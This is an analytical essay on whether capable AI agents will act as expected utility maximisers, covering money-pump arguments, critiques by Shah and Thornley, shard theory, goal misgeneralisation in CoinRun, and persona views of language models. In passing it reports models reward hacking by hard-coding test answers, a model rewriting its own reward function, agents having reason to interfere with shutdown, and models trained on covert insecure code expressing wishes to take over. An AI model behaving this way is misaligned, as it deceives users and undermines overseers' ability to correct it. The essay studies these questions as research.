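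The mathematical case has gaps, even without the empirical claims. No money pump exploits violations of continuity, and Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes whether there is a successful one for completeness. Yudkowsky says that his own demonstrations aren't proofs. He puts more weight on the number of separate theorems that lead to expected utility, which he describes as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". One of them, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, concerns rules for acting on observations. In Yudkowsky's summary, any such rule either matches Bayesian updating from some starting beliefs or does strictly worse than a rule that does. Having several theorems with similar conclusions makes it less likely that the result depends on one odd assumption. But they all describe what would happen to an inconsistent agent, so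 they don't show how often real agents lose anything or whether anyone corrects them.

The conclusion is also modest, since it means only that a capable agent's behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so a forecaster needs further reasons to think that the agent's function is simple enough to use for prediction.

### What would make agents more consistent

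In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture on his paper, Omohundro (2009) argues from self-modification. He imagines a chess-playing robot that can rewrite its own software. If it is also supposed to play checkers, it needs a way to decide how much each game matters. It also has reason to write its goals down explicitly, because its later versions will rewrite themselves too, and a small mistake could leave them pursuing different goals. He was therefore predicting that agents will have an internal objective, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem's conclusion that they act as if they had one.

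Omohundro also explained why AI might go further towards rationality than people or companies have. Competitors in markets and in nature punish only the kinds of irrational behaviour they are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI could examine its own structure and consider "all possible vulnerabilities", including ones that nobody has yet found. He said it would then remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources.

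It's less clear that an agent with cyclic preferences would approve of the repair. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales considers an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To break the cycle, it has to change one of these preferences. Suppose it makes the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then sometimes pay to exchange C for A, and its designer, which prefers C to A, will see this as paying to make things worse. The designer might still accept the change to prevent larger losses.

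Outside pressure can reduce wasteful behaviour whether or not the agent wants to change. If a training procedure rewards a system for finishing tasks, it will tend to weaken habits that waste effort on those tasks. Developers also abandon products that waste their customers' money.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) responded to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that we can't predict an AI's behaviour from coherence arguments, because they don't rule out any behaviour. Grace replied that they can still show that some behaviour is more likely. She argued that an agent whose actual motives conflict will be under pressure to change, even if an outsider can find a utility function that fits what it does.

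Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for no more than the $5 membership provided. If the assistant wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these differently each time, then the assistant, its makers and its user all have a reason to fix this inconsistency, even though one could also describe the assistant as wanting exactly this sequence of purchases.

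Grace guesses that the repaired agent will resemble the old one with fewer conflicts. An agent that used to value a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to acquire a strange new goal. It will also waste less, and so push harder towards its goals. This guess is plausible for an agent that starts with ordinary goals like earning money or completing tasks, and it is the part of her argument that would make the utility function useful for prediction.

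She is also cautious about how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still violate the independence axiom in Allais's lotteries. Software may change much faster, so the human record doesn't settle what will happen with AI. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace also wrote, lists what an agent would need to make itself consistent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. It must also face a realistic chance of loss large enough to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of that loss must motivate it to become consistent. A language model in ordinary use can't rewrite its own weights, so the pressure has to come mainly from its developers.

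### An agent that never meets a money pump

However, an agent that is vulnerable to money pumps loses nothing if it never meets one, and few traders know an agent's preferences well enough to arrange the right offers in the right order. Gustafsson regards the likelihood of meeting such a trader as irrelevant, because he thinks that whether your preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom you happen to meet. This defends his conclusion about rationality but doesn't support a forecast of how agents will act, and he says the argument doesn't aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful.

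Yudkowsky's better answer is that an inconsistent agent can waste resources even when no trader exploits it. He imagines a hospital administrator named Robert who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and would save three people. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over by doing the reverse. If no such rearrangement would save more lives, his choices will fit a single price per life, perhaps $500,000, even if he has no price in mind. The only exceptions will be a few items too large for what remains of his budget.

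The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants several things. In an example from Yudkowsky, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples because she valued oranges differently from one trade to the next. Nobody set out to exploit her, and her trading partners may not have known about one another.

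So the reply fails for trade-offs that an agent makes constantly. An AI agent that manages a budget, or divides computing time between tasks, will get less done if it values the same resource inconsistently, and anyone measuring its output can notice. The reply is much stronger for preferences that the agent rarely acts on. A cycle in its preferences among three outcomes that never come up together does the agent no harm, unless the agent looks for the cycle, as Omohundro expected.

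### Whether full consistency is worth the cost

Bales argues that avoiding exploitation wouldn't be enough to make an advanced AI an expected utility maximiser. One reason is that there is no money pump for agents that violate continuity. He also argues that developers, competition and the AI itself probably won't remove every exploitable weakness, because doing so has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it seems.

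Consistent preferences give an agent only limited protection, because they don't stop most of the ways people take advantage of one another. Fraudsters use false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the other side. An agent that met every condition of expected utility theory would be exposed to both. If its developers can put only limited effort into protecting it, they may do better by teaching it about financial markets than by searching its preferences for cycles.

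To act exactly like an expected utility maximiser, an agent would also have to get the right answer in every situation it could face, and no feasible amount of computation would be enough for detailed descriptions of the world. Bales accepts that an agent could still approximate this, especially in a narrow range of situations. Yudkowsky had anticipated the problem and suggested that people won't be able to see the remaining inconsistencies in a sufficiently capable machine, so it will look consistent to them. This could be true of a system far beyond human ability, but it doesn't cover systems whose mistakes people can still find.

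Bales cites company boards as evidence that organisations can succeed despite being exploitable in principle. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still use majority voting, even though their companies face fierce competition. Bales treats this evidence as only suggestive, and a board differs from a single agent because its members each want a say. But the example does show that a cycle can persist for a long time under competition when removing it would mean giving up something else.

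He thinks a weaker claim survives, which is that the effort to make AI capable will push it towards behaving like an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations that it is likely to encounter and where exploitation is a serious risk. With present methods, those will mostly be situations that resemble its training. The weaker claim gives much less reason to expect consistency between options that the agent has never had to trade off against each other, and forecasts about unprecedented situations often depend on those options.

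## The case that utility functions fit any behaviour, or need not fit rational behaviour

Rohin Shah, whose argument Grace was answering, held that the claim "capable agents will act like expected utility maximisers" is nearly empty, because every possible system already maximises some utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley held that the claim doesn't follow from the arguments for it, because an agent can avoid every sure loss without having a utility function. The two criticisms are compatible because Shah counts whole histories of the world as outcomes, and some utility function over histories fits any system, including Thornley's agent. Thornley means that the agent has no utility function over a fixed list of options, such as an apple or a pizza.

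### A utility function for a robot that only twitches

Shah set out his argument in 2018. It starts from a system's policy, the full rule that says what it does after any given history of inputs and actions. Call the policy π, and let h be a complete history, meaning everything the system observes and does from start to finish. Now define a utility function over histories:

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π prescribes at that point

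u(h) = 0 otherwise

A system that follows π produces only histories of the first kind. Chance may determine which one occurs, but each has utility 1, so the system's expected utility is 1. No system can have a higher expected utility, and any chance of departing from π makes it lower. A system that follows π therefore maximises expected utility under u, whatever π is.

Shah's version gave a point for each correct action and added up the points, which can fail if the system can stop early. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch twice and then switch itself off, but to keep twitching if it is still on after that. Following the policy earns three points. Refusing to switch off gives up one point but earns another for every later twitch, so the robot would score higher by breaking its policy. Scoring whole histories instead of single actions avoids this problem.

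Shah's main example was a robot that just twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. If the random numbers count among its inputs, the robot maximises u perfectly. A history in which a motor burns out also scores 1, so the robot has no reason to prevent that. But a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have reason to protect its motors, collect spare parts and stop people from switching it off. Both robots are expected utility maximisers, but only the second behaves in the way that worries forecasters.

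We also can't use u to predict anything, because we need to know the policy before we can write u down. Dennett's description of the lectern had the same problem.

The same freedom in defining outcomes weakens the money pump argument. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities, the traveller has lost $150 and ended up back at the start. But the traveller may have wanted a tour, which counts as a reason if the outcomes are whole trips. Grace similarly argues that nobody would accuse an airline of exploiting someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

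Shah thought people would probably build advanced AI systems that pursue goals, and he didn't conclude that such systems will be harmless. He claimed that the reasons to expect goal-directed systems are facts about people and how they build things, and that no theorem about rationality can replace those facts.

### Three ways to give the claim more content

One reply is to limit utility to outcomes, such as how much money the agent has or which city it is in, and ignore how it got there. The construction then fails, because two histories that end in the same place must have the same utility. Yudkowsky clearly had such outcomes in mind in his examples with apples and hospital budgets, and he later objected that Shah had missed the point. Training that grades a system on later results penalises strategies that run in circles, so it would remove a preference for circular trades, even though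 such a preference is logically possible. He thought the same was true of animals, which mostly behave as if they have ranked desires.

Yudkowsky is probably right about systems trained on tasks with checkable results, since such training tends to weaken wasteful habits. But this argument relies on a premise about what training rewards, which is the kind of premise Shah said was needed. It could also fail for some systems, such as a model trained mainly to imitate text, which isn't graded on what happens in the world afterwards.

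Another reply is to say that a system has a goal only if treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. The twitching robot fails this condition. We could predict it with a short program that models its mechanism, or with a longer one that models the whole world, scores every possible twitch and picks the best, but the longer program predicts no better. A strong chess program meets the condition, because looking for good moves is a far easier way to predict it than tracing its code. Dennett similarly required a real pattern to shorten the description.

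Shah answered that this may reflect the observer more than the system. Many people find it easiest to predict their laptop by imagining that it wants things, but they'd be wrong to worry about it taking over the world. This is a good objection if "most efficient" means most efficient for a particular person. It's weaker if the phrase means the shortest program that predicts accurately, since that doesn't depend on what the person knows about laptops. But nobody has a general method for finding the shortest program, so in practice we have to compare the predictors we can think of. Once we require simplicity, we also need evidence that a given system has a simple utility function, which the theorems don't provide.

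Some critics proposed using counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the system would have done if things had gone differently. For example, if we agree that a bacterium swimming in search of food spends energy to gain food, we can predict how a consistent bacterium would trade one for the other in conditions where we haven't yet observed it, and an experiment could prove us wrong. Shah accepted that the theorems have content in cases like this.

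But the agreement about energy and food is essential. A policy already specifies what the system does after every possible history, and u fits all of that behaviour. Adding counterfactuals therefore doesn't help as long as any difference between histories can count as a difference in outcome. Someone has to specify which resources matter, which again takes knowledge of the particular system.

### Ngo on applying coherence to real behaviour

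Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, broadly agreed with Shah but thought that limiting utility to outcomes raises its own problems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers an agent's preferences at a single moment, among mutually exclusive outcomes with known probabilities, whereas the forecast about capable agents is about what they do over a long period with imperfect information.

If outcomes are snapshots of the world, a utility function over outcomes can't represent some sensible goals. Ngo imagined an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false by the last year. Shah's example was a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the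 rest.

Real agents also never face exactly the same choice twice. Refusing an ice cream and accepting one a second later can be consistent, because the second offer leads to a slightly different outcome, in which you have an ice cream and remember having refused one. Most people would call the behaviour inconsistent because they don't care about that difference, but no axiom requires an agent to ignore it.

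An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything without being inconsistent. And if we don't know an agent's starting beliefs, there will always be some strange set of beliefs that makes all its observed actions sensible, since we can only observe a limited number of them.

We can fix each of these problems by making a judgement. We can treat the two ice creams as the same, rule out agents that are indifferent to almost everything, and insist on reasonable beliefs. Ngo concluded that the mathematical argument no longer applies once we've done this, and that we'd do better to talk about goal-directedness, which is more obviously a matter of judgement. This seems a sound objection to inferring consistency directly from behaviour. But someone could still choose a list of outcomes in advance, fit a utility function to some choices and test it on others. If the function passed,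 that would show it was useful for predicting choices among those outcomes.

Grace avoids the problem by looking inside the agent, arguing that conflicting motives put it under pressure to change. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. In the first, the couple is happily sitting and talking. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but we'd expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. A creature that twitches because of conflicting urges is like the second car.

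Ngo replied that Grace hadn't explained what an internal preference is, except by referring to the outcomes a system tends to favour, which brings the explanation back to behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character. Health points are clearly related to health, and might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be confused about livers. The analogy is a fair warning against treating utility as a component of the system. It is a weaker objection to Grace's claim about pressure, since we can recognise that a couple is in conflict without a theory of what desires are.

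Shah and Grace largely agreed in the end. Grace's argument is about how an agent that already has goals, however weak and conflicting, might come to pursue them more consistently. AI Impacts also notes that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour, so we still need a separate reason to expect an intelligent system to have goals.

### Completeness as an assumption

Thornley's criticism applies even if we've agreed on a list of outcomes. Yudkowsky had relied on a large family of theorems that all seemed to lead to expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the commonly cited ones and finds none showing that an agent risks an avoidable loss if it can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show which preferences a utility function can represent, but don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments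 describe sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but they only constrain the agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem also concerns avoidable losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Shah thought the title was misleading, and in the discussion below the post he proved a small theorem of the kind said to be missing. If an agent puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another, and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but pointed out that ruling out cycles does not establish that the agent has a utility function. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. By the end of the discussion, Shah and Thornley disagreed mainly about wording.

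Completeness matters because other arguments for expected utility depend on it. An agent could prefer A to B and B to C but have no ranking of A and C. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle, so the basic money pump can't exploit them. Gustafsson's pumps for full transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they can't support expected utility unless completeness is established.

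### A sure loss and a rule that prevents it

Suppose an agent can have a Fabergé egg (A), the same egg plus a dollar (A+), or its owner's long-lost wedding album (B). The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either version of the egg. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B.

No utility function over these three options fits the agent's preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, then u(A+) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A), so u(A+) = u(A). But the agent prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A).

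The money pump starts with the agent holding A+. A trader offers to swap it for B, and the agent may accept because it has no objection. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, although it could have kept both. This can happen even if the agent knew about both offers from the start.

Unlike Gustafsson's pump for cyclic preferences, this one lets the agent refuse at every step without going against its preferences. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A+, an agent following this rule won't accept A, so it keeps the album and loses nothing by its own standards.

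Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent choose the worse of two options it has ranked, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose it can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It will move on only if at least one of Y and Z is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires Z. Z can't be worse than Y, because then by transitivity it would be worse than X too. Both later options would then be worse than X, and the agent wouldn't have moved on.

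Yudkowsky's trader Alice starts with eight apples and one orange, and after three trades she has five apples and one orange. Suppose she prefers one basket to another only if it has more of one fruit and no less of the other. The rule allows her first trade, which gives her three oranges, and her second, which gives her two apples and two oranges. It blocks the third because five apples and one orange is worse than the basket she started with.

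But she could have done better by skipping the second trade and accepting the third, which would have given her three apples and two oranges. The rule stops her from ending up with less than she turned down, but she can still miss something better if she doesn't know which trades are coming. Thornley would say that this loss comes from ignorance rather than her preferences, since traders with complete preferences also miss good offers they didn't foresee.

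### Whether the rule completes the preferences

One objection is that the rule implicitly introduces a preference. Once the agent has given up A+, it will always choose B over A, so an outside observer might as well say that it prefers B. After enough trades, it could behave as if it had ranked every option.

Thornley answers that whether the agent has acquired a preference depends on what we mean by the word. If we mean only reliably choosing B over A, the agent has acquired one. If a preference for B over A also means taking any opportunity to raise the chance of B at the expense of A, the agent can follow the rule without having one. The timing also matters, because a maximiser has its whole ranking before any trader arrives, whereas this agent settles a comparison only when it meets offers that require it.

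An experiment could tell the two apart. When offered A and B, the agent may take either if it has never turned down A+, but will take B if it has. A utility function over A, A+ and B can't explain this difference. A utility function over whole histories can, since Shah's construction works for any policy, but we learn nothing new from that function.

Yudkowsky objected that exempting agents with missing preferences was like pointing out that nobody can exploit a rock. Thornley replied that the comparison fails because a rock can be described as indifferent between everything, which counts as having complete preferences. His agent has real preferences and acts on them, and it could be as powerful as you like. Others replied that an agent with a few gaps in its preferences needs only a tie-breaking rule to become a maximiser, which Thornley granted. But an agent with many gaps might behave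 quite differently, because its choices would depend heavily on the tie-breaking rule and on the offers it had already met.

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, and Gustafsson considers his argument for it compelling. His pump works only if the agent may accept A after giving up A+. This is natural if a rational agent should consider only what can still happen, since A+ is no longer available and the agent doesn't rank B above A. Someone who accepts this principle has a reason to reject Thornley's rule. But the principle is about what agents ought to do, and developers could still build a machine that records the options it has turned down and checks that record before each trade. Such a machine would escape the pump even if philosophers judged its reasoning irrational. The memory this rule requires grows with the number of offers.

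### Two people choosing a pizza

The strongest challenge to Thornley came from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. In *Why Subagents?*, he had earlier argued that a committee whose members must all agree to any change can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell accept that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses, but argue that it would still do better by completing its preferences. In their view, the committee's members have a reason to make a deal, after which the committee will act like a single maximiser.

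Their committee consists of the two of them sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David receive a series of offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

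They could agree to relax these vetoes. Suppose that, over many rounds, they get 100 chances to switch from mushroom to anchovy and 200 chances to switch from anchovy to pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David would lose too much anchovy. So John always allows the switch to anchovy, while David allows the switch to pepperoni half the time, chosen at random. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and 100 mushroom pizzas are in effect replaced by pepperoni. Each of them gains 100 units of utility.

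This works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third, as with A+, A and B. If the pattern never occurs, we can treat every missing preference as a tie, and a utility function exists. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a maximiser has no further reason to change. They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. For instance, the two people think ahead when making the deal but not when trading, and they need to agree about which offers are likely.

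Thornley's reply focuses on that lack of foresight. The committee loses out because it judges each swap on its own. An agent that could foresee both offers would trade mushroom for anchovy to get pepperoni, so it would gain nothing from the deal. An agent that couldn't foresee them wouldn't know it had missed anything, so it would have no reason to change its preferences. Either way, we shouldn't expect the agent to complete its preferences by itself.

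Completing an agent's preferences doesn't always help, even when something more far-sighted, such as a developer or a training process, shapes the agent in advance. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing A means missing a later chance of A+, and the other half, choosing B means missing a later chance of B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If A is the choice that misses out 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces the chance to 0.4. So the developer gains only by knowing which offer is more common.

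Training plausibly provides such knowledge for trade-offs that come up often, because it adjusts a system according to results the system itself may never have foreseen. The argument of *Why Not Subagents?* is therefore a reason to expect fewer gaps between options that a system regularly trades off. It gives little reason to expect a complete ranking of options that the system rarely or never has to choose between.

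Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they are useful but people can still shut them down. An agent that ranks every pair of outcomes will often prefer either that someone presses its shutdown button or that nobody does, so it may have a reason to interfere. Wentworth and Lorell recognised that their argument threatens this plan, because an agent that completes its own preferences might lose the property that made it safe.

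### How far each criticism reaches

Under Shah's construction, any behaviour maximises some utility function, provided that whole histories count as outcomes. Learning that a system can be represented this way is therefore no evidence for or against the system having an internal objective, or a utility function being useful for predicting its behaviour. A chess program, for example, fits both the trivial function and a useful one. Shah did expect a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to pursue goals in the ordinary sense, because a function has to be fairly simple for a system to contain it.

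Thornley's criticism concerns whether an agent's choices can be represented by a utility function over a fixed list of options, which is the kind of function forecasters need. An agent can avoid sure losses and still have no such function, so to infer that it maximises expected utility, we must also assume that its preferences are complete. A forecaster may therefore be able to rely on some of the agent's choices and not others. We could be confident that Thornley's agent will take the egg with the dollar over the egg alone, but to predict whether it will take the egg or the album, we might need to know what it has already turned down.

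Neither criticism rules out an internal objective. Alice could keep one score for apples and another for oranges, and accept only trades that lower neither. These scores would explicitly represent what she wants and guide everything she does, and researchers who looked inside her would find them. But the researchers would be wrong to assume that she must also have an exchange rate between apples and oranges.

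## The case that learned systems have many drives or many characters in place of one goal

Shah and Thornley asked what a capable agent's preferences could be like in principle. Other researchers start from how neural networks are trained, and doubt that training will produce a system with one goal. Some expect it to produce a collection of drives that are triggered by different circumstances. Others, thinking mainly of language models, expect a system that can play many characters, depending largely on the conversation.

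### What reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. People often describe the trained system as trying to maximise its reward. If they were right, predicting its behaviour would be much easier, because the developers would already know its utility function.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that training an agent with reward usually doesn't make it a reward optimiser, which he defined as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to recognise trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin in similar situations, because it was doing those things before the press.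 The robot wasn't thinking about the button at the time, so the presses don't strengthen any tendency to think about it.

The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. Turner saw no reason why it would then try to press the button. It chooses actions using habits and plans about putting trash away, so it has a reason to avoid becoming a robot that cares about buttons and leaves the trash where it is.

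Turner accepted that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. But if the reward comes only when the agent reaches a certain place, training selects just as strongly for reaching that place, and if the place contains the only red object around, it selects for reaching red objects too. Turner also pointed out that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce creatures whose main aim is to pass them on.

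Some textbook algorithms provably arrive at whichever policy earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table estimating how good each state is, and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent following the table would eventually go there. Turner replied that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

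Turner's argument is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that reward becomes the goal by definition, but it is weaker as a forecast. Turner limited it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

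Turner has also withdrawn one of his reasons. In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, he says he had expected systems to learn about reward only after training had given them other goals. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a habit of thinking about it. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself.

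Models often cheat on tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers that a test expects, which many people call reward hacking. Turner describes this as finding an unintended way to pass, which doesn't show that the model cares about the reward signal. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering by one model but weak evidence about later agents, and an agent could value reward without tampering. Turner accepts that different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even when a model writes about getting a higher reward, the phrase may only refer to doing well.

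### Drives that depend on the situation

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, developed this picture into shard theory. A shard is a set of dispositions that training built up in certain situations and that similar situations later activate. In Turner's example, someone who enjoys a pizza with friends strengthens several dispositions, including looking forward to the company, remembering that the shop is nearby, and lifting the slice when hungry. None of these is a desire for reward, and each becomes active under different conditions.

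Shards can involve planning as well as reflexes. The robot's trash shard might lead it to fetch a ladder to reach a bottle on the roof. When several shards are active, they compete, and the surroundings affect which has more influence. Such an agent can pursue real goals competently without having a fixed rate at which it would trade one for another.

An agent with many competing drives may not stay that way. Grace argued that conflicting motives put an agent under pressure to change, and drives that often conflict might settle into a compromise, as John and David could over their pizza. Shard theory therefore fits best where an agent has had little occasion to reconcile its drives. It also shares a weakness with Shah's all-purpose utility function, since one can explain any behaviour afterwards by adding another shard. To predict behaviour with the theory, one has to specify in advance which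 drives a particular course of training will produce.

### A game in which two goals earned the same reward

An early experiment showed how hard that is, even in a simple video game. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

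"Reach the coin" and "go as far right as possible" therefore earned the same reward. When the coin was then put in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

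The agent still gets many coins, because they often lie in its path. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere.

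This result shows that an agent's goal can differ from its reward, but this agent may still have a single goal. A utility function that gives higher scores for being further right predicts its behaviour well. Two follow-up tests give stronger evidence for many drives.

The network had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was coming. The training procedure used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent trying to maximise the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actual agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. Anyone who had found the critic inside the network and taken it for the agent's internal objective would have predicted the wrong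 behaviour.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so keys were always scarce. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. This looks much more like a drive triggered by seeing keys than a plan to open chests.

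These were small networks trained on only one game. Language models start with far more information, including about what their developers probably want, so they may make the same mistakes less often. Still, several goals can fit the same training record, and a forecaster who has only that record can't tell them apart.

### Language models as players of characters

A model that predicts text has to predict what people in the text will do and say. If Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the model can better predict how the story continues by keeping track of what each of them wants and knows. It can do this for a huge variety of people without having to share any of their goals.

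In a 2023 paper on role play, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of a chat assistant as many possible characters instead of one. They illustrated this with twenty questions, a game in which one player picks an object and answers questions about it. A language model can play without having picked anything. If someone reruns the last step, the model may reveal a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Similarly, many characters remain compatible with the conversation so far. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) sums up this view of language models as "superpositions of billions of possible characters, not one stable identity".

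*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. The paper compares the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in its story. On this account, we can sensibly discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals even if the network has none.

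Marks and colleagues predict the effects of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond that way. This helps explain a result that surprised many researchers. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes a malicious character more probable. If training only strengthened the habits it rewarded, we'd expect the damage to stay mostly within coding. The broad effect disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it is then what a helpful assistant would do. The code is essentially the same in both cases, which is strong evidence that the effect depends on the kind of character the code suggests.

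Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that found an internal feature controlling much of this misbehaviour. Researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting the feature. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training had brought out a type of character the model had already learned.

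Other behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was portraying a knowledgeable assistant badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If humanlike behaviour comes from the character and all other behaviour comes from the network's mistakes in portraying it, almost nothing the system does could count against the theory. The safest evidence comes from cases where the theory predicts something specific in advance, such as the effect of changing the prompt in the insecure code experiment.

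They are also unsure whether the characters account for everything. On what they call the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the network is like an alien creature wearing a mask, and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. If so, someone could understand the Assistant perfectly and still fail to predict the system. They also note that features a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret than features it acquired later, so current methods could exaggerate how much of the system consists of familiar characters.

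### Measuring how far a model moves from its usual character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured characters directly in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They asked each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and to answer 240 questions in each role under five sets of instructions. They averaged the model's internal activity while it answered in each role, then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

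The most important direction was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and consultants, reviewers and evaluators were at the other. Each model's default Assistant was almost at the consultant end, past nearly all of the roles. On the other main directions, it was somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues used this to define an "Assistant axis", which runs from the average role to the default Assistant.

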